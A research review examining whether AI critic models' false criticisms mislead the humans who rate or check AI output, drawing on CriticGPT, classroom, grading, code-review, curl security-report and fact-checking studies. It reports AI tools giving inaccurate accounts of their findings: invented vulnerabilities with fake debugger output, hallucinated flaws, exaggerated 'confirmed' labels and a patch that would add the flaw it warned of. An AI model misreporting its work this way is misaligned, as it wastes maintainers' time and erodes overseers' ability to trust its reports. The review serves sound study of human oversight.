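The researchers take this as confirmation that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in the training data. That would follow if contractors agreed only with correct critiques. But the same 24% could also arise if critiques persuaded contractors that sound answers were bad. The following invented cases all describe 100 answers that CriticGPT has flagged:

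| | Answers with a substantial flaw | Flawed answers downgraded | Other answers downgraded | Total downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only real catches | 24 | 24 | 0 of 76 | 24 |
| Mostly real catches | 40 | 20 | 4 of 60 | 24 |
| Mostly persuasion | 6 | 6 | 18 of 94 | 24 |

In the first case the critic guides raters very well. In the last, its critiques lower the ratings of about one in five answers that did not deserve it. Knowing that contractors downgraded 24 of the 100 answers is not enough to tell these cases apart, but it does mean that at most 24% of the flagged answers received a substantially lower rating because of a false critique. Contractors did not substantially downgrade the other 76%, so they often resisted CriticGPT, or at least did not consider its complaints serious. The 24% does not include smaller reductions in rating.

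The 6% may be too low a baseline, because contractors with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to describe "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT is any good, the answers it flags are worse than average, and a second rater would downgrade more of them even without reading a critique. If that rater would downgrade 12% of the flagged answers, for example, the critiques would account for 12 of the 24 percentage points instead of 18.

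Having other contractors rate the same flagged answers without critiques would remove this problem. But it would not show whether a critique revealed a real error or persuaded the rater of a false one, because contractors without critiques also miss real errors. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which answers are sound, either from careful expert checks or from an objective test. They could then show raters false critiques of sound answers and count how many ratings fall.

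Recchia and colleagues have assembled suitable material, a collection that includes 1,266 AI-written arguments for and against proposed programs, with experts' notes on the arguments that are wrong. Some of these arguments correctly call a program flawed but give the wrong reason. A rater who accepted one of them would reach the right verdict because of a false comment.

### Choosing between a right and a wrong program

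McAleese and colleagues ran one evaluation with objectively correct answers, using problems like those in programming contests. A contest problem comes with a set of tests that a correct program must pass. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems many times until they had pairs of programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both programs with an AI critique of each and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code.

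Contractors with critiques did slightly better than those without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Contractors were much less accurate on harder problems, with or without a critique, so they had plenty of room to improve.

The researchers attribute this result to the critic having too little computation. Finding a correct solution to a hard problem took many attempts, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs in the resulting solutions. The critic was also an early version, about the size of GPT-4 and without the search procedure. Later critics can run programs, so this result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

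The test is relevant to false comments because one program in each pair was known to be correct. Any claim that this program fails was false unless the tests had missed a real bug, which was rare. The researchers could have counted how often contractors rejected the correct program after reading such a claim, but they published only overall accuracy. A small overall effect can be the sum of larger ones that mostly cancel out. Suppose contractors without help choose correctly in 70 of 100 pairs. If critiques correct 10 of their mistakes but cause 8 new ones, they will choose correctly in 72, the same result as if critiques had corrected two mistakes and caused none.

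Before they settled on asking raters to list flaws, Saunders and colleagues had raters choose between answers and used the combined judgment of five people as the correct choice. Comments written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate. Comments written by the model produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance, and the researchers dropped the test because it took too much work. In both projects, AI comments clearly increased the number of flaws that raters reported, but the researchers could not show that the comments helped raters pick the better answer.

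Later experiments with known answers have also had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of AI help. It also found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

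## How often students, teachers and developers act on bad AI criticism

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to students and in grades shown to teachers, much as Riley and colleagues did with translations. There is far more data on software developers, but most of it shows only whether someone changed the code.

### Students revising their own proposals

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their view in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then wrote eight suggestions for revising each draft. On the researchers' instructions, four were sound and four were flawed:

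| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Cite an accurate, relevant theory | Cite an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| Data | Add relevant details about data collection | Add an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Make a feasible improvement to the method | Add an illogical interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | Fix a real problem of clarity, organization or grammar | Put the hypothesis after a long background passage, which is wrong for a proposal |

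Every student saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes, but the instructors did not tell them to look for errors. Tao and colleagues checked 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were as intended. One of the other five was meant to be sound but addressed a hallucinated flaw, a writing problem that the draft did not have.

The main comparison involved 129 students, of whom 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

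| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions adopted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions adopted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who adopted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Flawed share of adopted suggestions | 45% | 32% |

Half of the suggestions were flawed, so students who only clicked filtered out very little. Having to give reasons reduced students' adoption of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Their adoption of sound suggestions rose slightly, but that could be due to chance.

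The requirement lowered adoption of all four kinds of flaw. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the requirement had no effect) was 0.002 for the invented theory, 0.006 for the wrong structure, 0.017 for the irrelevant data and 0.026 for the illogical interpretation.

The written reasons show that students often rejected a bad suggestion without noticing what was wrong with it. Only 14 of the 64 students wrote that the invented theory or its references were false or doubtful. Twenty-four students objected that the theory contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Those 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. Students did better on the illogical interpretation, where 22 identified the error in reasoning. Those who accepted flawed suggestions mostly gave vague approval, such as "it's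 reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice."

Asking students to decide on each suggestion separately did not help by itself. Tao and colleagues gave a third group a single choice to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as commercial writing assistants often do. In that group 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who decided on each suggestion separately. A software fault spoiled the later choices of students who picked "some", so only this first choice is usable. The fall from 31% to 16% when students had to give reasons narrowly missed statistical significance.

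The experiment cannot show why the requirement worked. Writing a reason takes time, and a request for reasons may also hint that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would also have lowered adoption of sound suggestions.

They also warn against treating the adoption rates as estimates of ordinary use, because half of the suggestions were flawed, a far larger share than current models produce. Only the comparison between the groups is meaningful. The rate in ordinary use could be higher, because seeing so many bad suggestions in one list may have made students more suspicious than usual, or lower, because the exercise was ungraded and gave them little reason to check carefully.

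Most of these suggestions also differ from a critic model's comments because they recommend an addition and only imply that something is missing. A student who added the irrelevant data source made the proposal worse but may never have believed the draft had a flaw. A rater who accepts a hallucinated flaw has to believe it exists, or at least not doubt it enough to reject it.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

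*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) is a preregistered experiment that tested whether 1,339 working teachers across Greece would correct a plainly wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the proposed grade was too harsh and the fair grade was 8. For others, only one was correct, so the proposed grade was too generous and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Teachers then gave their own grade.

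A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points from the fair grade. The table gives the average distance for each group.

| Proposed grade | Labeled as a colleague's | Labeled as an AI system's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When a proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought an AI system had proposed it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The unadjusted difference in averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%.

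When the grade was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis of both scenarios together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters. It found that the label had a significantly larger effect on harsh grades than on generous ones.

Teachers still contested false criticism more than false praise. Under both labels, they stayed further from the fair grade when the proposed grade was too generous. One likely reason is that teachers dislike giving a 2. Several wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading, which would make them more willing to raise a harsh grade than to lower a generous one. The AI label weakened this pattern, narrowing the gap between the two rows from about 0.5 points for a colleague's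 grade to 0.2 for an AI system's. Raters scoring a chatbot's answer have no student to be kind to, so they may contest false criticism even less.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a strict AI grader because strictness makes it seem competent. Their evidence is weak, because teachers answered the questions about competence after they had graded, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios.

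The task took almost no expertise because the list gave teachers everything they needed to work out the fair grade, so their errors came from deference or from their own views about grading. The researchers expect experts who miss visible errors to also miss the subtler ones a real critic makes. Real graders also face time pressure and fatigue, which could make them rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment.

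### What a code change proves

The largest adoption figures come from software. According to Trębacz and colleagues, when OpenAI's code reviewer comments on a pull request, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. More than 80% of the reactions users leave on the reviewer's comments are positive.

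These figures suggest that developers find the reviewer useful, but they do not measure how often it is right. If it posts 100 comments, 20 of them false, and developers change the code after 53, those 53 could include all 20 false comments or none.

A developer may act on a false review comment because it sounds convincing, or because making a harmless change takes less time than arguing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which examined 278,790 review conversations, notes that developers also change lines for reasons unrelated to the comments on them. At OpenAI, developers often make the change with help from Codex, which runs on the same underlying model as the reviewer. One model can therefore report a nonexistent problem and then write the fix, while a person does little more than approve both.

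When a code author doesn't respond to a comment, the reason is just as unclear. In Murphy-Hill's survey of developers, 45% reported that authors did not engage with AI comments and 53% that the comments were too long or complex, so some authors may ignore a comment without having judged it. Others may agree with it but have no time to act. Counting changes also misses some effects of comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of AI review tools on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that many comments, especially vague ones, led to no change, but some of these still made developers think and influenced later work.

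The gap between 46% and 53% may exist because the reviewer raises more false alarms about AI-written code, or because people care less about fixing code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect measures, and conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need a follow-up bug fix. This is more informative than adoption, because acting on false comments would not reduce later bugs.

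Researchers could instead ask experts to judge each comment, but experts from outside the project often can't. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) collected 1,290 review comments from ChatGPT, of which 1,189 matched nothing a human reviewer had written. The researchers planned to sort these into meaningful and not meaningful, but gave up on a simple split. Some comments were correct but too generic to act on, and others were hard for anyone outside the project to judge.

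*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) used developers' replies to examine why they turned down comments from three AI coding tools. The most common reason was that the supposed flaw was a deliberate design decision. The second was that the suggestion was incorrect, which accounted for 12.6% of cases for Cursor, 14% for Copilot and 20.6% for Codex. Like Anthropic's count of findings that its engineers marked as incorrect, these figures include only errors that developers noticed.

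### Maintainers who check every report

Open-source software maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared project, come closest to giving expert verdicts on everything an AI reports. The best documented case is curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the project's experience with AI-generated security reports for several years.

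Many of the early reports were made up. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described one from May 2025. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and it included a proof of concept and fake output from a debugger, a program for inspecting running code. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. He estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. Curl had paid $500 to $10,000 for each confirmed flaw, but it stopped in January 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless reports.

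The later reports are much better, and their usual fault is exaggeration. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) gives his verdicts on a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model, and his *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives his verdicts on a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects.

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
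| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report labeled all five of its findings "confirmed", but curl's security team spent hours investigating them and rejected three because the project's documentation already described the behavior. In the November scan, 41 of the 45 findings were real flaws, but only five were security vulnerabilities by the team's standards. A maintainer who believed every label would have treated 36 ordinary bugs as security problems, which wastes time but does not damage the code.

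According to Stenberg, the scanner got one of its 45 findings backwards, and the patch it suggested would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about. If the team had applied the patch, a count of adopted suggestions would have included it as a success. A lack of action is also weak evidence that a finding is wrong. When Stenberg wrote, the team had not yet addressed eleven bugs from the same scan, although it accepted that they were real.

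Linux developers disagree about a similar tool. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch (proposed change) sent to the main mailing list for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Andrew Morton, who manages the kernel's memory-management patches, counted the replies to the reviews he had passed on. In 22 cases the author said the patch needed changes, in 2 cases the author said it did not, and in 1 case the answer was unclear. Another 10 to 15 authors had not replied. Morton called this "a really high hit rate".

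Stoakes (2026), another memory-management developer, disagreed in an email reply. Morton had counted a review as a hit if it was right about at least one thing. In Stoakes's experience, only about half of the comments were valid. Both can be correct, because a review with more comments is more likely to contain at least one valid one. If half of all comments are valid, independently of one another, 94% of reviews with four comments will contain a valid one, which is close to Morton's 92% (22 of 24 clear replies).

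Stoakes also worried that new contributors might repeatedly rewrite their patches to satisfy hallucinated comments until a human reviewer told them to stop. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) points out that an AI reviewer could cause more bugs than it catches if developers act on its convincing false comments. Another reader called this worry overblown, saying they had not yet seen the tool be wrong when it stated firmly that something was a bug.

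Other kernel developers consider the false alarms tolerable. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, writes that most of the developers he had discussed it with found the rate acceptable, and that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions instead". Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, reports that developers of the ext4 file system first sent the reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer, and were satisfied enough to start sending them to the whole ext4 mailing list. Neither developer reports how often anyone acted on a false comment.

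### What expertise, time and ownership change

The word "acceptance" covers different actions in these settings, so the rates are not comparable. The raters in OpenAI's experiments accepted a comment by putting it in a critique or leaving it there. The other groups did something else:

| | Whose work | What counts as acceptance | Who decided what was wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | The student's own | Asking the AI to make the change | The researchers, who planted the flaws | 65% of flawed suggestions, or 41% with reasons |
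| Goulas and colleagues | Another person's | Staying close to the wrong grade | The researchers, from the marked answers | 1.6 of 3 points of error left, for harsh AI grades |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author's, or an AI's | Changing the code after a comment | Nobody | 52.7% of all comments, right or wrong |
| *curl on OSS-Scanner* | The project's | Confirming the claim after an investigation | The maintainers | 5 of 45 as vulnerabilities, 41 of 45 as real flaws |

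Only the first two rows measure how people respond to advice that is definitely bad, and both come from artificial tasks. The curl figures show how often the maintainers thought the AI was right, but not how often they were fooled.

Expertise helps people reject a false criticism when it gives them the fact that refutes it. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, core developers wrote 81 of the 112 replies (72%) that defended a deliberate design decision, but only 48% of the replies that called a suggestion incorrect. Occasional contributors can often see that a suggestion is wrong on its face, but may not know that odd-looking code was written that way on purpose. AI reviewers can also lack this kind of information. *SWR-Bench* (2025) attributed 13 of 100 false alarms from one AI reviewer to missing information about the project's conventions.

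This may partly explain why *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that less experienced contributors were more likely to act on specific comments. They may make more mistakes that deserve a comment, or be less able to tell when a comment is wrong. General education protects people less than knowledge of the particular work does. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who had advanced degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

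Checking AI criticism takes time, even for experts. In the Cornell-led experiment, among students who did not have to give reasons, those who adopted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, or about seven seconds per suggestion, while the others took two minutes. Hurrying may have led students to accept suggestions uncritically, or those who had already decided to accept everything may have had nothing to think about. The curl team took hours over five findings, and Stenberg writes that it now receives more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026), a developer who used the Linux reviewer, describes rejecting its false alarms as a good way to learn, but says that people in a hurry could see it purely as a burden. He had also let some of the tool's proposed solutions confuse him.

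People have a reason to check AI criticism of their own work, because they bear the consequences of acting on it. The students were revising their own proposals, but nobody graded the revisions, and 46% of the students said they had used AI while drafting, so some may have felt little attachment to the text. The teachers were grading an invented exercise, and even in a real class, an uncorrected harsh grade would hurt the student rather than the teacher. Curl's maintainers have a much stronger reason to check, because a bad patch would reach billions of devices under their name.

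Owners can also be too quick to dismiss criticism. Stenberg writes that he cannot help taking complaints about curl personally. The curl team raised its standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability during 2026. Some of the 36 findings the team classed as ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so fewer of the scanner's findings may have been exaggerated than the table shows.

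## Whether stated reasons make a false critique more convincing

AI critics usually give reasons for their comments. For example, a critic might write that a function crashes on an empty list because line 4 reads the first item before checking that there is one, instead of writing only that the function crashes. Authors need the explanation to know what to fix, but it is less clear whether the explanation helps raters reject false claims.

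### Two arguments

One argument is that reasons expose false claims. It has three premises:

1. A reason gives the rater something definite to check.
2. If the claim is false, its reason fails the check.
3. Raters do check.

If a critic's explanation points to line 4 but line 3 already handles the empty list, a rater who follows the explanation will probably notice, while a rater given only a flag has to work through the whole function. On this argument, raters should accept fewer false claims when the critic explains them.

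The opposing argument is that reasons persuade:

1. A critic can write a fluent reason for a false claim as easily as for a true one.
2. Raters take a plausible reason as a sign that the claim is true.
3. Raters have too little time to get past that impression.

Each argument could be right about different comments. Raters can most reliably see through the reason given for a false claim when they have everything they need to test it, such as when the critique cites a failing test that anyone can run. If the reason concerns a code library they don't know, they may check it carefully and still find nothing wrong.

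Testing either argument requires true claims as well as false ones. Suppose reasons raise the acceptance of false claims from 30% to 40%. If they also raise the acceptance of true claims from 60% to 90%, raters have become better at telling the two apart. If the acceptance of true claims rises only to 70%, raters have become more willing to accept claims whether or not they are true. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

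According to Jain and colleagues' summary, two older studies suggested that explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that help which leads people to follow a correct AI also leads them to follow a mistaken one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that people checking facts avoided this problem when they saw retrieved passages instead of the AI's own explanation.

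### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to comparing claims given with and without reasons. They built an AI fact-checker to assess the same 1,918 Gemini sentences that their unassisted raters had judged. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web, quotes evidence word for word, explains whether each claim is accurate and gives a verdict on the sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

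The fact-checker was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers wanted people to rate these sentences and the AI to rate the rest, so they needed to know which kind of help would improve people's ratings when the AI was often wrong.

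The study divided online workers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, such as its search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw a "debate" between two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone who got help also saw warnings that it could be misleading. Raters took about four minutes per sentence.

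The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The researchers published exact figures for only some groups, so the entries marked "about" or "at least" are calculated from their averages and regression results.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
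| Verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict | at least 78% | about 53% to 57% |
| Verdict and confidence | at least 78% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% |

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence did statistically significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse, but not significantly. Evidence was the only form of help that improved ratings when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong, and the only one that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

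Without help, raters reached the same verdict as the AI on 71.3% of the sentences it got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. When they saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict, the figures were 86% and about 55%, a gap of 31 points. They agreed with the AI about 15 points more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling its correct verdicts from its mistakes. With evidence alone, the gap grew to 43 points.

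This mostly supports the argument that reasons persuade, with two reservations. The researchers compared each kind of help with no help, but did not test whether a verdict with reasoning differed from a verdict alone. Raters also over-relied when they saw a verdict with a confidence score, although the scores contain no argument and were always low for these sentences. Raters may defer to a verdict with any kind of support.

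The study also provides some evidence that an AI can argue for a false claim about as well as for a true one. Raters in the debate group saw a full case for each verdict, one of which had to be wrong, and were right 64.9% of the time, no better than raters without help. If the true case had usually looked stronger, they should have improved. However, the debate had twice as much text as any other kind of help, and the raters may have given up reading it.

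The way outputs were selected may have made wrong verdicts more convincing. When several runs had reached the majority verdict, raters saw the output that scored highest with a reward model trained on human preferences. When that verdict was wrong, they therefore saw the argument for it that people were most likely to prefer.

Lack of time does not explain the over-reliance well, since raters took longer with every kind of help than without it. The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, rating 67.1% correctly compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

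A verdict with reasoning can still be worth showing if the AI is right often enough. In this study, showing one improved raters' results by about 15 points when the AI was right and worsened them by about 16 when it was wrong, so it helps on average when the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In a later round, the AI got 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences right, and raters who had its help did better than those who didn't. The calculation is less favorable for a critic that mostly reviews sound answers, because most of its flags may be false.

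The AI's help became less useful as raters gained practice. In the later round, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Those who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence together were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly worse than raters without help. Raters had improved at the task but had not learned to set aside the AI's bad advice. Many had probably practiced on similar tasks without the AI, so they may have had little chance to learn when to distrust it.

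### Whether people check the reasons

A reason can expose a false claim only if someone reads it, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people often don't. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, and others learned how much each fact about the student had counted toward the AI's prediction, through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

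In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the option that the AI had not suggested. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI's suggestion in that task matched everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. Across the study, they spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that disagreed. A rater who already suspects an answer is wrong may likewise accept a critic's false claim without reading the explanation.

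People read more when the AI disagreed with them, but this did not protect them. Text raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer more than sixfold compared with no explanation, while highlighting the same information had no significant effect. The effect of text was significantly weaker for people who had used AI before:

| Response to text explanations | No experience with AI | Experience with AI |
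|---|---|---|
| Abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| Abandoned a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 76.7% | 51.1% |

The newcomers switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Only 74 people saw text explanations, and Spillner and colleagues present this breakdown as descriptive, not as a formal test. Experience did not help with every format, since bar charts misled experienced users in 59.0% of cases.

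People check much more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI's verdict and a certainty score. The AI was wrong on half of them. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the AI's two source documents without leaving the page.

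In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments, in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. But explanations reduced checking, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of people given the two kinds of explanation. Some participants did use explanations as the exposure argument predicts. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

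*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for that argument. In the study, 90 people rated ten statements about visitors to a shopping website, four of them false, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Average rating | No explanation | Program code and its output | Citations to the steps of the analysis |
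|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| False statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the false statements slightly higher than the true ones. With the code, they became more confident in the true statements and unsure about the false ones, although 16 of the 30 people in that group were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The code made some errors easy to find. For example, a figure was over 2,000 times higher in one statement, but the code gave 1,844.

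The citation result is weaker evidence about false critiques, because the system had already marked the false statements in red. The marks were bare flags with supporting evidence. Nobody saw a true statement marked in red, which would have been the equivalent of a hallucinated flaw.

### What quotations and bare flags can do

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI retrained their critic model to support its comments with quotations from the summary, the source text or both. When a rater clicked on a comment, the interface highlighted the quotations and provided buttons that scrolled to them. Raters found no more flaws than before but saved a little under a minute. Simply highlighting the longest stretch of words that the comment shared with the text saved almost as much time, so most of the benefit probably came from showing raters where to look.

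The researchers did not report whether quotations changed how many invalid comments raters accepted. Quotations could help raters check a comment that a summary contradicts the text, by letting them compare two passages. Quotations help less with the most common kind of comment, that the summary leaves something out. A quotation can show that the text mentions a detail, but the rater still has to judge whether the summary needed it.

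The same project also found that a model can notice flaws it fails to explain. Saunders and colleagues had their model choose between pairs of its own summaries in two ways. In one, it picked the summary it rated less likely to contain a flaw, without explaining why. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. The first method picked the better summary more reliably. The model's flaw ratings also separated honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones better than a score based on its best critique did.

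A flag without reasons can therefore carry information that a critic's stated reasons lack. It could show a rater which answers to check carefully without suggesting a possibly false explanation of what is wrong. But the rater then has to find the flaw alone, which is the work critics are supposed to save. The gap between noticing flaws and explaining them could also shrink in newer models, and on some artificial tasks, such as addition, critiques did better than the model's estimate.

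Saunders and colleagues hoped that better critics would be able to explain every flaw they noticed but unable to write convincing critiques of sound answers. If critics couldn't make a sound answer look flawed, raters could reasonably trust a convincing critique.

### How persuasive a wrong explanation is

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasons help at all when people have no way to check an answer. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answer, another saw an explanation arguing that it was correct, and a third saw arguments for and against it. The other two saw either the AI's reasoning trace (the text it produces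 while working on a problem) or a summary of it.

The table compares these results, calculated from the published accuracy figures, with those of Warren and colleagues. In one study, "accepted" means that participants judged the answer correct; in the other, it means that they chose to use the AI's verdict instead of doing more research.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
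|---|---|---|---|
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| **Warren and colleagues** | | | |
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

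In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points and of right answers by about 14, so people got slightly better at telling them apart. This fits poorly with the paper's description of one-sided explanations and reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative". Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Arguments on both sides were the only help that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. Participants who thought they could solve a problem gained most from the reasoning traces and summaries, which fits the idea that a reason is more useful to someone who can follow it.

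In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts. The researchers chose enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small one is still possible. People who saw an explanation used wrong verdicts 4 points more often and right ones 3 points more often than people who saw none. This resembles the pattern at Google DeepMind but is much weaker. Easy access to the documents may have limited the harm, or the explanations may have been less convincing because they came from a fairly small AI model.

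According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers were worse at recognizing errors when the answers were more plausible and better written. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written arguments changed people's views of which everyday inferences were plausible, and could make implausible ones seem more likely. A false critique of code doesn't have to change a reader's view as much, since programs often do have bugs.

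People can still notice visibly bad arguments. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers rated comments with fallacious reasoning 1.47 points lower than sound ones when nothing indicated who had written them, and 1.28 points lower when a label said an AI had. The difference fell to 0.42 when a label said a human had written them. Readers may therefore check a critic model's reasons less carefully when a person presents them under their own name. But a hallucinated flaw often follows validly from a false fact, such as a wrong description of what a library function does, and checking the logic doesn't expose that.

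AI judges can also be too easily persuaded, which matters if a second model screens critiques before people see them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on answers with and without explanations. When the explanations were plausible, the judges rejected right answers about 11 points less often and wrong answers less often by a similar amount, so they became more lenient but not clearly better at telling the two apart. Filler that only looked like an explanation made them slightly stricter, and explanations that did not match the question made them much stricter. The judges seem to have checked whether an explanation was relevant more than whether it was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were nearly immune to the effect.

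### How far a fact-check resembles a critique

The Google DeepMind study is relevant to AI critics because a verdict that a sentence is inaccurate is a claim that the text has a flaw, and the reasoning behind the verdict resembles the explanation in a critique. Raters in the study also had a realistic task and judged AI-written text. However, the study differs from critique in several ways.

A critic only claims that flaws exist, while a fact-checker can also wrongly say that a sentence is accurate. The AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Raters who believed it accepted a hallucinated flaw when it called an accurate sentence inaccurate, and overlooked a real flaw when it called an inaccurate sentence accurate. Jain and colleagues do not separate the two errors. The Greek teachers who corrected wrong grades contested harsh ones more than generous ones, so raters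 might resist a hallucinated flaw more than a false assurance.

Factual claims are also easier to check than much of what critics write about. A rater can search the web for a claim's subject and compare the claim with a source, but false bug reports are often harder to refute. Raters will therefore be less likely to notice when the reasons in a critique are wrong, which strengthens the case that those reasons persuade them.

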